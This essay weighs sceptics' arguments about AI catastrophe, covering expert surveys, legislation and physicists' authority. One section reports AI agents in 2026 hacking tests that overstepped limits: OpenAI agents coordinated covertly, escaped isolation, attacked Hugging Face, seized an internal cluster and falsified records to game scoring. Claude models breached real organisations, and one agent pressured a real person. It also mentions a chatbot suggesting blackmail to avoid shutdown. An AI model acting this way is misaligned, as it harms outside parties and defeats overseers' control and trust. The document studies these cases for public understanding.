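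Hallucination offers some protection, because a long plan fails if it relies on an invented fact. If each of a hundred steps has a 2 per cent chance of a fatal error, the plan succeeds only about 13 per cent of the time. The protection is weakest where the system can test each step and try again. A program that attacks a computer can check at once whether the attack worked, much as a prover can use Lean to check whether its proof is valid. Making models express uncertainty would help patients and students, but it would also make the models better at planning.

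Poor generalisation can make a model safer or more dangerous, depending on what fails to generalise. If a model is helpless in any situation unlike its training, it will probably be bad at taking power, which no model has practised. But training in good behaviour also relies on examples, and a model may stop following it in situations that its developers didn't foresee. The worst case would be a system whose abilities carry over to new situations while its good behaviour doesn't. The results in mathematics show that abilities can carry over further than Hossenfelder expected, but they aren't evidence that good behaviour does too.

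## Does the danger come from people or from the systems, and does talk of extinction distract?

The best-known sceptics worry more about people than about how machines behave. Hossenfelder fears people who would use a superintelligence to rule the world more than she fears the superintelligence itself. In Collier's examples, AI does harm only through the actions of an employer, a bank or a careless user. Osborne and Ball think that stories about rogue AI let companies avoid responsibility. Two claims in these arguments can be tested against evidence: that AI systems do harm only when people direct them to, and that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI does now.

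### Harm that nobody ordered

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on a test of hacking skill. Each was supposed to work alone. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other organisations. Two METR employees and a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits, and OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report.

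As far as the investigators could tell, the agents were trying to pass the test. Many had received tasks that the test's makers hadn't realized were impossible. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the right answers anyway, but they believed that the scoring program would also check how they had got them. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face were looking for clues about the scoring program. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack could not have raised any agent's score.

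The investigators inferred this motive from the agents' written reasoning, the text a model produces while it works out what to do. This is the best evidence available, but a model's stated reason for an action isn't always what caused it. The investigators also had about 1,300 very long transcripts and left much of the reading to AI agents, which they say are often unreliable. An employee of Hugging Face, which investigated the attack separately, reached a similar view of the motive, telling Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

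Some of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one that called the plan "arguably unauthorized" but carried on because it was still seeking a solution. OpenAI concludes that AI agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed".

Anthropic responded to the news by searching 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude got into the real systems of three organisations in six of those runs. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach had noticed. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, which was untrue because of a misunderstanding with the contractor that ran the tests. The company saw no evidence that any model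 had pursued a goal of its own.

The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, identified its target as a real company in all four of its runs but continued the attack. Claude Mythos 5 noted that its plan would be a real attack if this were the real internet, then concluded that it was not, partly because it took the date, 2026, as proof that the setting was fake. The newest model, which Anthropic uses only for research, concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic finds this encouraging but admits that six runs are not an experiment.

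The third case comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Between 25 and 28 July it tested seven models on hacking problems in 122 runs. AISI found that in 10 of the runs an agent had acted against real people or organisations without permission, 19 times in all. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and the other two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its misuse filters switched off. Scientific American reported that the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had not escaped from anything. In the worst sequence, Mythos 5 tried over some time to get a real person to accept its code, but the person refused. The institute called this its clearest example of an agent behaving in a sustained and possibly deceptive way towards a real person without being instructed to. The programmer Simon Willison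 (2026) quotes the institute's technical paper, according to which the attempts failed and did no known harm.

About one run in 23,500 went wrong at Anthropic, compared with one in twelve at AISI. This gap is little evidence of a difference between the models, since Anthropic meant to isolate its tests and AISI had left its own open. It does suggest that bad behaviour can be rare mainly because models seldom have the opportunity.

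If "direct" means choosing the victim, the first claim is false, because nobody at OpenAI chose Hugging Face. But if it means setting the machines to work, removing safeguards and leaving a way out, people had a part in all three cases. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls such conduct "genie behavior", an apt name because the genie in a story grants a wish in a way the wisher never wanted. The sceptics need the first meaning, because only that one would make a machine safe in the hands of people who mean well.

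All three cases come from tests in which people had asked a model to break into something, so they are weak evidence about how a model behaves when asked to book a flight. The Decoder reports that METR has documented a wider set of 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left their test environments or faked results. Nobody has counted the tasks that went well over the same period, so we can't tell how often such incidents happen.

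### Kaplan's verdict of negligence

Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, gave a sceptical reading of the Hugging Face attack in September 2026, in a conversation with the political scientist Yascha Mounk. Kaplan has argued that we may already have something like AGI, but he thinks AI is about as likely to wipe out humanity as aliens are. He calls it "a made-up risk" that people have picked up from films. He sees AI systems as products that can do a lot of damage, just as a badly designed toy can choke a child. He warned Mounk that he would object whenever Mounk described them in human terms.

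In Kaplan's account, OpenAI first turned off the model's safety controls, which he considers reasonable in a test and compares to cutting a car's brake line to see what happens. He says the thousand agents were copies of a single program running at once, not a recruited group. He also says that the test environment failed and the agents didn't break out of it, and that the people responsible for it would now rather talk about rogue AI than about their own "incompetence and negligence".

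There is plenty of evidence for the negligence. OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). By OpenAI's own timeline, an agent left the first unauthorised message for other agents on 12 May. An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't realise what it meant. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, 68 days after the first message.

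But he is wrong that the agents didn't break out. OpenAI writes that they got around controls designed to isolate them. Weak security explains why they succeeded but not why they tried, and a car rolling downhill without brakes isn't trying to do anything. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reported that the company itself concluded the failure was as much one of alignment as of security.

Kaplan's point about the single program is nearly right. At least two models took part, but Ryan Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood, estimates that one of them, which OpenAI keeps for internal use, did roughly 95 per cent of the work. Running many copies of one program can still add to the danger. If a thousand unrelated programs each had a 1 per cent chance of misbehaving, about ten would do so and the rest might raise the alarm. Copies of one program have the same faults, so in the same situation they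 may all go wrong together. The agents in this case also influenced one another. When one hesitated over whether an action was authorised, another posted an order to go ahead, with a six-minute deadline.

His complaint about describing AI in human terms has support. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people see human traits in chatbots, warns that organisations may exaggerate the independence of AI systems and so hide the human decisions around them. But we can describe the attack without such terms. A program that OpenAI had assigned to one task issued commands that compromised the servers of a company outside the test. This description is as worrying as the one with swarms and recruits. The comparison with aliens fails because several companies are openly trying to build a superintelligence, while nobody is trying to bring aliens here.

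### From accidents to extinction

OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot", and some people took it as one. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is by somebody who works for an AI safety organisation but had privately found the extreme scenarios silly. The writer used to scoff at the idea that an AI being tested in a laboratory would decide to get out. After July, the writer came to see a serious loss of control as the default outcome unless society responds, but still thinks we will probably avoid it. The writer admits that these beliefs are "heavily vibes based".

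People can conclude more from a vivid event than it proves, so it helps to compare the attack with the four steps of the argument for catastrophe. The attack is good evidence that models can hack, which is one of the abilities in the first step. It is also good evidence for the second step, because the agents pursued a high score in ways that nobody at OpenAI wanted.

The evidence on the third step, that systems resist correction or gain power, is mixed. OpenAI found that some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and began collecting access and passwords that might be useful to the group. People who fear a takeover have long predicted this behaviour. But Greenblatt writes that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". They falsified small parts of their own records in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, but their target was the scoring program.

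The agents also showed no drive to survive. Some volunteered to end their own runs early so that the others could learn how the scoring worked. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because if many copies share an aim, people can switch off any one of them without stopping the rest from pursuing it.

The fourth step, a permanent loss of control, didn't happen. OpenAI began shutting down the runs on the day of the alarm and reports no effect on its customers' data. But between 13 and 19 July, agents also gained full control of a research cluster inside OpenAI. This is the event most relevant to a takeover, because a system that controlled its maker's computers could interfere with the people trying to correct it. METR and Redwood's investigation didn't cover it, so the public account comes from OpenAI, which consulted security firms such as CrowdStrike.

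We can't estimate the chance of extinction by counting accidents like these. Engineers in other industries have learnt that small accidents and disasters often have different causes. BP's refinery in Texas City, for example, had a good record on minor injuries before the explosion that killed fifteen people there in 2005. Neither a run of hacking incidents nor a quiet year would therefore settle whether something far worse is coming. But after the 2026 cases, someone who says that machines are dangerous only in the wrong hands has to explain why three organisations, all trying to make AI safe or at least to measure its dangers, lost track of what their agents were doing.

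### Whether one fear crowds out another

The claim that talk of extinction is a distraction became prominent soon after the extinction statement of May 2023. In June, *Nature*'s editors wrote that people should stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already poses risks, and that "fearmongering narratives" were not constructive. The philosopher Huw Price replied in *Big bang, low bar* that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it.

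A committee of the House of Lords later took a position between the two, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The committee considered apocalyptic fears exaggerated and didn't want them to distract policymakers from cyber attacks, child abuse material and disinformation, but it would not rule out catastrophe. The article objects to both sides from the standpoint of poorer countries. It argues that wealthy people try to reduce future suffering while ignorant of suffering that already exists, and that the usual lists of immediate harms don't capture what AI does in the global South.

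Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested one version of the claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. Participants in the first and third were all American, and half of those in the second were British. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the items would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated what AI could do in the first study, how likely and how serious the effects would be in the second, and all three in the third.

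The frightening items raised people's belief that AI could cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third, equivalent to about one person in four moving up a whole point. If the distraction claim were right, the same readers should also have become less concerned about immediate harms. The table shows how their ratings of those harms changed.

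| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier study | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| AI can cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (first study) | +0.12 |
| They are likely (1 to 10) | +0.36 (second study) | +0.07 |
| They would be serious (1 to 10) | −0.42 (second study) | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance and corrected for the number of tests, because three or four would pass the usual 5 per cent test by luck even if the headlines had no effect. After the correction, only the +0.18 is clearly more than chance, and it goes against the distraction claim. The −0.42 supports the claim but narrowly misses the threshold, with a corrected *P* of 0.051. The drop did not appear again in the third study, which was larger. A simple average of the two results is about −0.16 on a ten-point scale, which is small and may not be a real effect.

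People in all conditions thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. This is decent evidence that frightening headlines don't make the public forget about bias or lost jobs, at least in the minutes after reading them. The experiment didn't measure the effect of years of such headlines.

The survey evidence also doesn't address the more serious version of the claim, which concerns institutions. A respondent can worry more about extinction without worrying less about anything else, but parliaments have limited time and regulators have limited staff. Stilgoe fears that rules written for an imagined future will leave today's powerful companies alone, and no survey of the public can settle whether they will. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* likewise accepts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but regards the effect on political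 agendas, funding and regulators' attention as an open question.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions several links in the causal chain behind the institutional version of the distraction argument. Critics say that talk of extinction produces hype and investment, which draw attention away from present harms. But ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the talk of extinction, so ending that talk might change little. More investment also doesn't necessarily mean less attention to harm, since companies worry about scandals that damage their brands. The paper finds one link more plausible, saying that executives could certainly distract from present harms by resisting regulation and offering to regulate themselves instead.

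Critics who call talk of extinction a distraction also assume part of what they need to prove. Legislators would be wasting their time on extinction if the risk were negligible, but a 10 per cent risk would justify the attention. Present harms and existential risks may also be linked. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the damage AI already does to societies could make other existential risks worse. For instance, a country whose citizens can't agree on basic facts would handle a pandemic badly.

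### Machines without owners

Bareis and colleagues make a related complaint about scholars. They reviewed 81 papers, chosen from 233 entries in two large databases, to see what picture of AI scholars took for granted. At least two of the three reviewers read each paper.

Most of the papers present AI as a lone competitor that plays against humanity at chess, Go or some benchmark, steadily improves and eventually wins. Almost none discuss who owns the machine, who pays for it, where its chips come from or what laws apply to it. Among the few exceptions Bareis and colleagues found, one paper points to physical and economic bottlenecks, and another compares the market economy itself to a machine that has escaped control. Many of the papers also put numbers on the future. One estimates a 5 per cent chance that somebody will develop AGI within a few years, and another argues that AI will have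 permanently disempowered humanity by 2100. Bareis and colleagues think such figures make speculation look like measurement and turn authors into "experts".

The events of July 2026 support this criticism. An explanation of the attack on Hugging Face has to include the faulty test, the warnings that didn't reach the right people and the company's decision to run the agents with fewer safeguards, as well as the model's abilities. Research on AI risk that leaves companies out will misjudge how such attacks happen.

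Bareis and colleagues go further and conclude that loss of control is better seen as a "wishful worry" than as a plausible future that policymakers must prioritise, but their evidence doesn't support that. A paper can ignore chip factories and still be right that a capable system would resist correction. They also treat the probabilities as rhetoric, but "wishful worry" is a judgement of probability too, and they offer no better estimate. The agents' transcripts are better evidence of whether an agent would leave its test environment than a review of metaphors is.

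### What lawmakers did

If talk of extinction crowded out present harms, we would expect to see it in legislation. Bareis and colleagues report critics' view that bills such as California's SB 1047 steer American politics towards speculative threats. That bill, which the Center for AI Safety helped to draft, would have required safety tests for the most powerful models and made their developers liable for catastrophes. But in September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and signed several laws against a present harm, deepfakes, which are realistic fake images and recordings.

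A year later California acted on both. On 29 September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. The law defines a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars in damage, so it covers disasters far smaller than extinction. Two weeks later he signed SB 243, which makes companies that offer companion chatbots take precautions when users talk about suicide. Both laws took effect on 1 January 2026.

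The pattern elsewhere is similar. The European Union's AI Act began to apply in stages in 2025. Its first bans, in February, covered practices such as social scoring and the use of AI to read employees' emotions. Duties for the makers of general-purpose models followed in August. Makers of the most powerful models must assess large-scale risks, which include loss of control according to the accompanying code of practice. Bengio chaired one of the groups that wrote the code, and Bareis and colleagues rightly mention this as a sign of how much influence the existential-risk camp has gained, but the bans on present abuses took effect first. The US Congress passed the Take It Down Act in April 2025 against intimate images published without consent, including those made with AI, but it has passed no comparable law about catastrophic risk.

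The strongest opposition has been to regulation of either kind. In 2025 some Republicans in Congress tried to impose a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which would have blocked rules on chatbots for children as well as rules on catastrophe. The Senate rejected the plan 99 to 1. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future of AI, and the investor Marc Andreessen has mocked the fear that AI will kill us. These statements are hard to reconcile with the suggestion by Bareis and colleagues that the two men have helped to move existential risk to the centre of American policy.

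A list of laws can't show which others might have passed if people had talked less about extinction, and some of the competition for attention happens inside institutions. When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it told the staff to concentrate on the gravest dangers, such as weapons, and on crimes like fraud and child abuse. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, objected that the government had cut bias from the Security Institute's work. Bias did lose out to other harms in this case, but to threats to national security and ordinary crime as much as to extinction.

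Some measures address both concerns. The Decoder reported that after the Hugging Face attack, METR asked AI companies to track such incidents and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. Osborne could support this because an investigation would establish which company was at fault, and people who fear an AI takeover could support it because the same investigation would reveal what the agents were trying to do.

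## What a physicist's authority is worth on this question

Most people who watch a video about AI can't check its claims, so they have to decide how far to trust the speaker. Hossenfelder and Collier earned much of their audience's trust by explaining physics. Philosophers have long argued about whether such trust should carry over to other subjects.

### Experts outside their own field

Nathan Ballantyne (2019), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, describes experts who pass judgement on questions in fields where they lack competence. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace, then promoted large doses of vitamin C as medicine. When researchers found that the doses did not work as he claimed, Pauling accused the medical establishment of fraud and careless science. Ballantyne also has in mind celebrity academics, whom people ask about everything. *On “Epistemic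 Trespassing” and Intellectual Modesty*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes his mock question, "So what do you have to say about philosophy, Neil deGrasse Tyson?"

An outsider may not know the relevant evidence, or may know it but lack the skill to interpret it, and either gap is hard for the outsider to notice. Ballantyne and Dunning, in *Trespassing Onto Other Experts’ Turf*, stress that this happens to trained experts as well as novices. Collier's mistake about mortgages looks like a lack of skill, since she had the regulator's press release and misread it. Osborne's claim about thermodynamics, by contrast, was within his own field, but the limit he invoked is far too loose to support his conclusion.

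In *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, the economics writer Noah Smith asks who gets to draw the boundaries. He reads Ballantyne as telling people to stay within their own fields, and his title suggests the opposite offence, in which a group claims a question as its property. That reading is a little unfair, because Ballantyne considers trespassing unavoidable when so much research crosses disciplines, and asks for modesty rather than silence. But Smith's worry applies well to AI catastrophe. A small circle of people wrote about it for years before most academics took an interest, which doesn't make them right.

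It is also unclear whose field a physicist would be trespassing on. Machine-learning researchers know most about what models can do and how training shapes their behaviour. People who study computer security, power grids, war and government are at least as qualified as those researchers to judge whether a hostile system could seize power and keep it. Economists study how growth changes when machines do research, and physicists can work out how much energy computing requires. Ballantyne calls such questions "hybridized", because answering them takes evidence and skills from several fields.

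So the charge of trespassing is weaker here than it was against Pauling, who contradicted doctors about medicine. But AI researchers lose some of their authority for the same reason. Hinton's work on neural networks qualifies him to say what they may learn to do, but not to predict how an army or a parliament would respond. A machine-learning researcher's opinion still counts for more than a physicist's, because the researcher has expertise in more steps of the argument, including the two that can now be tested.

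### Goldman's five tests

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a layperson can choose between two experts who disagree. He proposes looking at their arguments, how many other experts agree with each of them, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records.

Laypeople often can't judge the arguments directly, because the arguments depend on facts they don't know. Goldman suggests that they can still watch how each expert handles the other's objections. An expert who keeps answering them probably has the better case, though a quick talker can give the same impression. This test is harder to apply on YouTube, where the opponent is rarely there to object. Hossenfelder does fairly well in her reply to Aschenbrenner, because she read all 165 pages and responded to his figures. But she had no answer to the point that better algorithms could make up for a shortage of power.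 AI researchers don't always do better. Hubinger, as Ball complained, gave no derivation of his 10 per cent that anyone could criticise.

Agreement counts for much less if the experts copy one another. Suppose a question has two possible answers that seem equally likely, and an expert picks the right one 70 per cent of the time. If three such experts reach the same answer independently, the odds that it is right are

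0.7³ ÷ 0.3³ ≈ 12.7 to 1

If two of them are repeating the first, the odds stay at 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.3 to 1. People at the leading AI companies read the same essays, and the companies hire from one another, so a hundred worried employees provide fewer than a hundred independent pieces of evidence.

Hossenfelder and Collier seem to have reached their views separately, but they share little except a lack of alarm about machines taking over. Other physicists, such as Hawking and Tegmark, came to the opposite conclusion. AI researchers have answered several surveys about AI catastrophe, but there appears to be no such survey of physicists, so physicists who dismiss the danger speak only for themselves.

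### What AI researchers say in surveys

The best-known surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research group where Katja Grace has led them since 2016. Her team's 2024 paper, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, reports the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. In one question, researchers estimated how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Among the 1,321 who answered it, the median was 5 per cent and the mean 16.2 per cent.

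The mean is much higher than the median because a minority gave very high numbers. If nine people say 5 per cent and one says 100 per cent, the median is 5 per cent and the mean is 14.5 per cent. News reports that quote only the mean make the typical researcher sound more worried than they are.

Wording also mattered. Grace and colleagues asked other participants about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI, and got a median of 10 per cent. The two medians are inconsistent as probabilities, since losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction and can't be more likely than all of them together. Different people answered each question, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the answers evidently depend on what a question brings to mind. According to DailyAI, the share who gave at least a 10 per cent chance ranged from 37.8 to 51.4 per cent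 depending on the question.

AI Impacts held its next survey in December 2024 and released it in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, gives a median of 10 per cent and a mean of 18.3 per cent for the general question. When the group pooled three versions of the question, with 1,489 answers, 51 per cent of researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent. The median had doubled in a year, but people like round numbers such as 5 and 10, so a modest change in opinion can move the median from one to the other.

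AI Impacts sent its survey to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10 per cent, compared with 15 per cent the year before. The 51 per cent who gave at least a one-in-ten chance amount to about 760 people. Their share of everyone invited could be anywhere from under 4 per cent, if all those who did not answer disagreed with them, to 96 per cent, if they all agreed, though neither extreme is plausible. The survey would overstate concern if worried researchers were more likely to reply. Grace and colleagues tried to prevent this in the earlier survey by revealing little about its contents in the invitation.

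An audience at Harvard shows how strong self-selection can be. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how people attending an event on the subject answered an adapted version of the same question. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5 per cent, three times that of the AI researchers.

The AI Impacts sample could be skewed in either direction. Such surveys may overrepresent researchers who expect a lot from their field, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). People at the leading companies, who have seen the newest models, are probably underrepresented because their employers now publish less in the venues where AI Impacts finds people to survey.

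The survey's forecasts of when machines will overtake people are even more sensitive to wording. Researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about machines being able to take over every occupation, they gave the same chance by 2098. The two descriptions are very similar, and Portfolio reports that the survey's organisers can't fully explain the 56-year gap. Anyone who quotes 2042 as the expert view should also mention 2098.

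Extinction wasn't these researchers' top worry. Eighty-three per cent were substantially or extremely concerned about AI spreading false information such as deepfakes, compared with 46 per cent about a powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, of whom only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern. A person can consistently give extinction a 10 per cent chance and still worry more about something else.

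The researchers agree with the physicists on some points. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that in October 2026 the site Cybernews polled 103 people who had published on AI or machine learning. Most saw the greatest dangers in what people would do with AI, which is close to the views of Hossenfelder and Collier, and 52 per cent thought, as Hossenfelder does, that AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough. But 30 per cent found it very plausible, and another 33 per cent somewhat plausible, that a self-improving system would be a major risk to humanity within five years. With so few respondents, each figure could be off by 10 points from chance alone.

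Definitions of catastrophe vary as well. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025 and gave 18 of the risks more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nothing changed. But an outcome could count as catastrophic if it cost more than $100 billion, as a single bad hurricane can.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) states, without citing a survey, that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species. The AI Impacts question set no date, so its results don't contradict this claim about imminent danger, but they show that many AI researchers take the danger seriously. A viewer who hears a physicist call it nonsense should know that about half of the AI researchers who replied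 put the chance at one in ten or higher, though these estimates are informed guesses at best.

### Credentials, interests and track records

Goldman's third test favours AI researchers, though less than it seems to. Hossenfelder and Collier have doctorates in theoretical physics, while Hinton and Bengio won the Turing Award for their work on neural networks. These honours show that other experts think highly of their work, but none of them was awarded for skill at predicting unprecedented catastrophes.

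The test of interests is harder to score. Employees of AI companies often own shares, and critics say that frightening stories about AI make the product look powerful. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, replies that the companies discourage their staff from talking about extinction, which would make little sense if they were using fear to advertise. This is a good reply to the crudest version of the charge. But a company may want its chief executive to talk about the danger in general terms while its engineers keep quiet about details, so the staff's silence doesn't fully clear the executives of the charge.

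Some insiders acknowledge that their own views may be biased. In the autumn of 2026 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies how AI could evade human control, released interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Geoffrey Irving compared the chance of extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda put it at 10 per cent or more and called that absurdly high. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her. Palisade admits that it found interviewees through its own contacts and that safety teams are overrepresented.

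Physicists on YouTube have no comparable stake in AI companies, which is a real advantage. They do have a stake in their audiences.

Goldman's last test, an expert's track record, is the most useful one when laypeople can apply it. They can't follow the calculation behind a predicted eclipse, but they can check whether it happens on time. Nobody can build up a track record on extinction, because no one would be left to confirm a correct forecast. We can only look at forecasts on related questions, and nearly everybody has done badly on those. In the 2016 AI Impacts survey, researchers gave even odds of machines outdoing people at every task by 2061. That date was 2059 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 a year later. Judging by their own later answers, researchers had underestimated the pace of progress, the opposite of Simon's and Minsky's mistake.

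Hossenfelder's record is mixed. She was right to doubt Aschenbrenner's power forecast for 2028, at least for a single site. Her claim that language models can't get beyond their training data held up much worse, and within a year models had produced the clearest evidence against it.

### What an outsider can add

Physicists learn to make a rough estimate before doing a long calculation, such as whether the answer is nearer to a thousand or a billion. This exposes many bad ideas with little work. Hossenfelder did something similar when she asked how many power stations a 100-gigawatt cluster would need. Anyone who can multiply can follow this kind of reasoning, so when a physicist shows the arithmetic, viewers don't have to rely on the physicist's authority, and it hardly matters whether the subject is outside physics.

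Ball makes a bolder claim for outsiders, that working in the AI industry makes people worse at judging its future. One reason he could be right is that people who expect AGI are more likely to apply for jobs at companies trying to build it, so agreement among employees would partly reflect who applied. Irving's estimate of even odds, far above the wider field's median of 10 per cent, is consistent with this. But insiders might also give higher estimates because they are better informed, and we can't tell from the surveys which explanation is true.

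The first argument against relying on an outsider is that AI changes quickly. Hossenfelder makes five videos a week about all of science, so she can't follow AI as closely as someone who works on it. Even a fair description of the models can be out of date within months, and many viewers will see the video long after that.

Habits from physics may also mislead physicists. They work with laws that forbid some things absolutely, so they can reject a perpetual-motion machine without examining its design. Machine learning has few such laws, and someone used to them may be too quick to treat a stubborn fault as a fundamental limit, as Hossenfelder did when she called three problems unsolvable. This is a guess about her reasoning, but it would explain why she and Osborne both present practical obstacles as permanent.

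### Gell-Mann amnesia

Viewers also have bad habits, one of which the novelist Michael Crichton described in a 2002 talk. A reader finds a newspaper article on a subject they know well full of mistakes, then turns the page and believes the same newspaper on foreign affairs. Crichton called this Gell-Mann amnesia because he had discussed it with the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, and he joked that a famous name would make the idea sound more important.

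Collier made a video about the effect, and the data scientist who found her through it then caught her in an error about his own industry. How much less he should trust the rest of her work depends on why she made the error. If she is careless with documents in general, he should expect similar errors on subjects he can't check, but if she just doesn't know how banks lend, her physics may be excellent. One mistake can't show which explanation is right, though it gives him a reason to check another of her claims before relying on it.

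The physics channels also create the opposite risk, that a viewer who has found a presenter reliable on black holes will assume she is equally reliable on neural networks. Knowing about such effects gives little protection. Crichton, who had trained as a doctor, went on to write a thriller attacking climate science and testified about the subject before a US Senate committee.

### What YouTube rewards

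Some science channels teach settled knowledge, while others offer the presenter's own judgement. The former particle theorist behind 4gravitons, now a science journalist, explains the difference in a set of posts that opens with *The Weird Incentives of Word Count*. Teachers often take grants to cover a particular subject, much as foundations pay for children's television, and few people object. People who want an independent judgement have more reason to care who is paying. He reports that donors from the effective altruism movement apparently approached Hossenfelder about making videos on AI risk, and he thinks approaching her was a mistake because her followers come for her judgement. The same offer would have been reasonable for many other channels, but viewers can't always tell which kind of channel they are watching.

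Much of this money now goes to videos that warn about AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer found that Control AI's own YouTube videos had received just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration got 1.6 million and a SciShow episode it sponsored got 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects and plans to spend $100,000 a month. An eight-week fellowship in Berkeley required creators to devote 60 per cent of their output to AI's effects on society. In July 2026 nearly 60 people lived rent-free at another Berkeley programme in exchange for posting a short video every day. Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us* reports that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute paid part of the cost. The programme allowed videos on any subject, so the funding supported practice and company more than particular messages.

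A sponsored video doesn't always show what its presenter thinks. Hank Green, whose channel took sponsorship from Control AI, told the Inquirer that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". He added that he is an optimist, takes all the views seriously and wants his audience to hear a range of them. He has also interviewed critics of AI hype without a sponsor. People who watched only the sponsored episode could easily have thought he was much more worried about AI than he is.

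Titles distort things further. Drew Spartz, who runs Species, a channel about AI danger, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it might use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Hardly anyone watched at first. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail from deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views.

The sceptics face the same temptation. Hossenfelder called three problems unfixable but seemed to have some hope for one of them, and Collier's title is gloomier than the description underneath it. Titles can easily mislead people about a presenter's view.

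### Hossenfelder's attacks on academic science

The sharpest criticism of Hossenfelder concerns what she says about physics. In the McGill Office for Science and Society's *Sabine Hossenfelder Asks If Science Is Dying. It’s Not* (2025), the science communicator Jonathan Jarry praises her gift for explaining difficult ideas. But he objects to videos in which she says that physics is dying, most academic research is "almost certainly" worthless, and science as a whole is failing. The preview image for one video had "Academia is Communism" in large red letters. Jarry lists successes such as the Higgs boson, gravitational waves and mRNA vaccines, and argues that her language helps politicians who want to cut research.

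Jarry suspects audience capture, in which creators see which videos do well and gradually give their audience more of the same, but he says only that he can't rule it out. Her attacks on science tend to get more views than her teaching, he writes, and more views bring more advertising, better sponsors and more donors. At the time she was receiving 14,750 Canadian dollars a month through the donation site Patreon, or about 177,000 a year. High viewing figures can't prove audience capture, because someone who sincerely believed physics was in crisis would make the same videos and get the same views.

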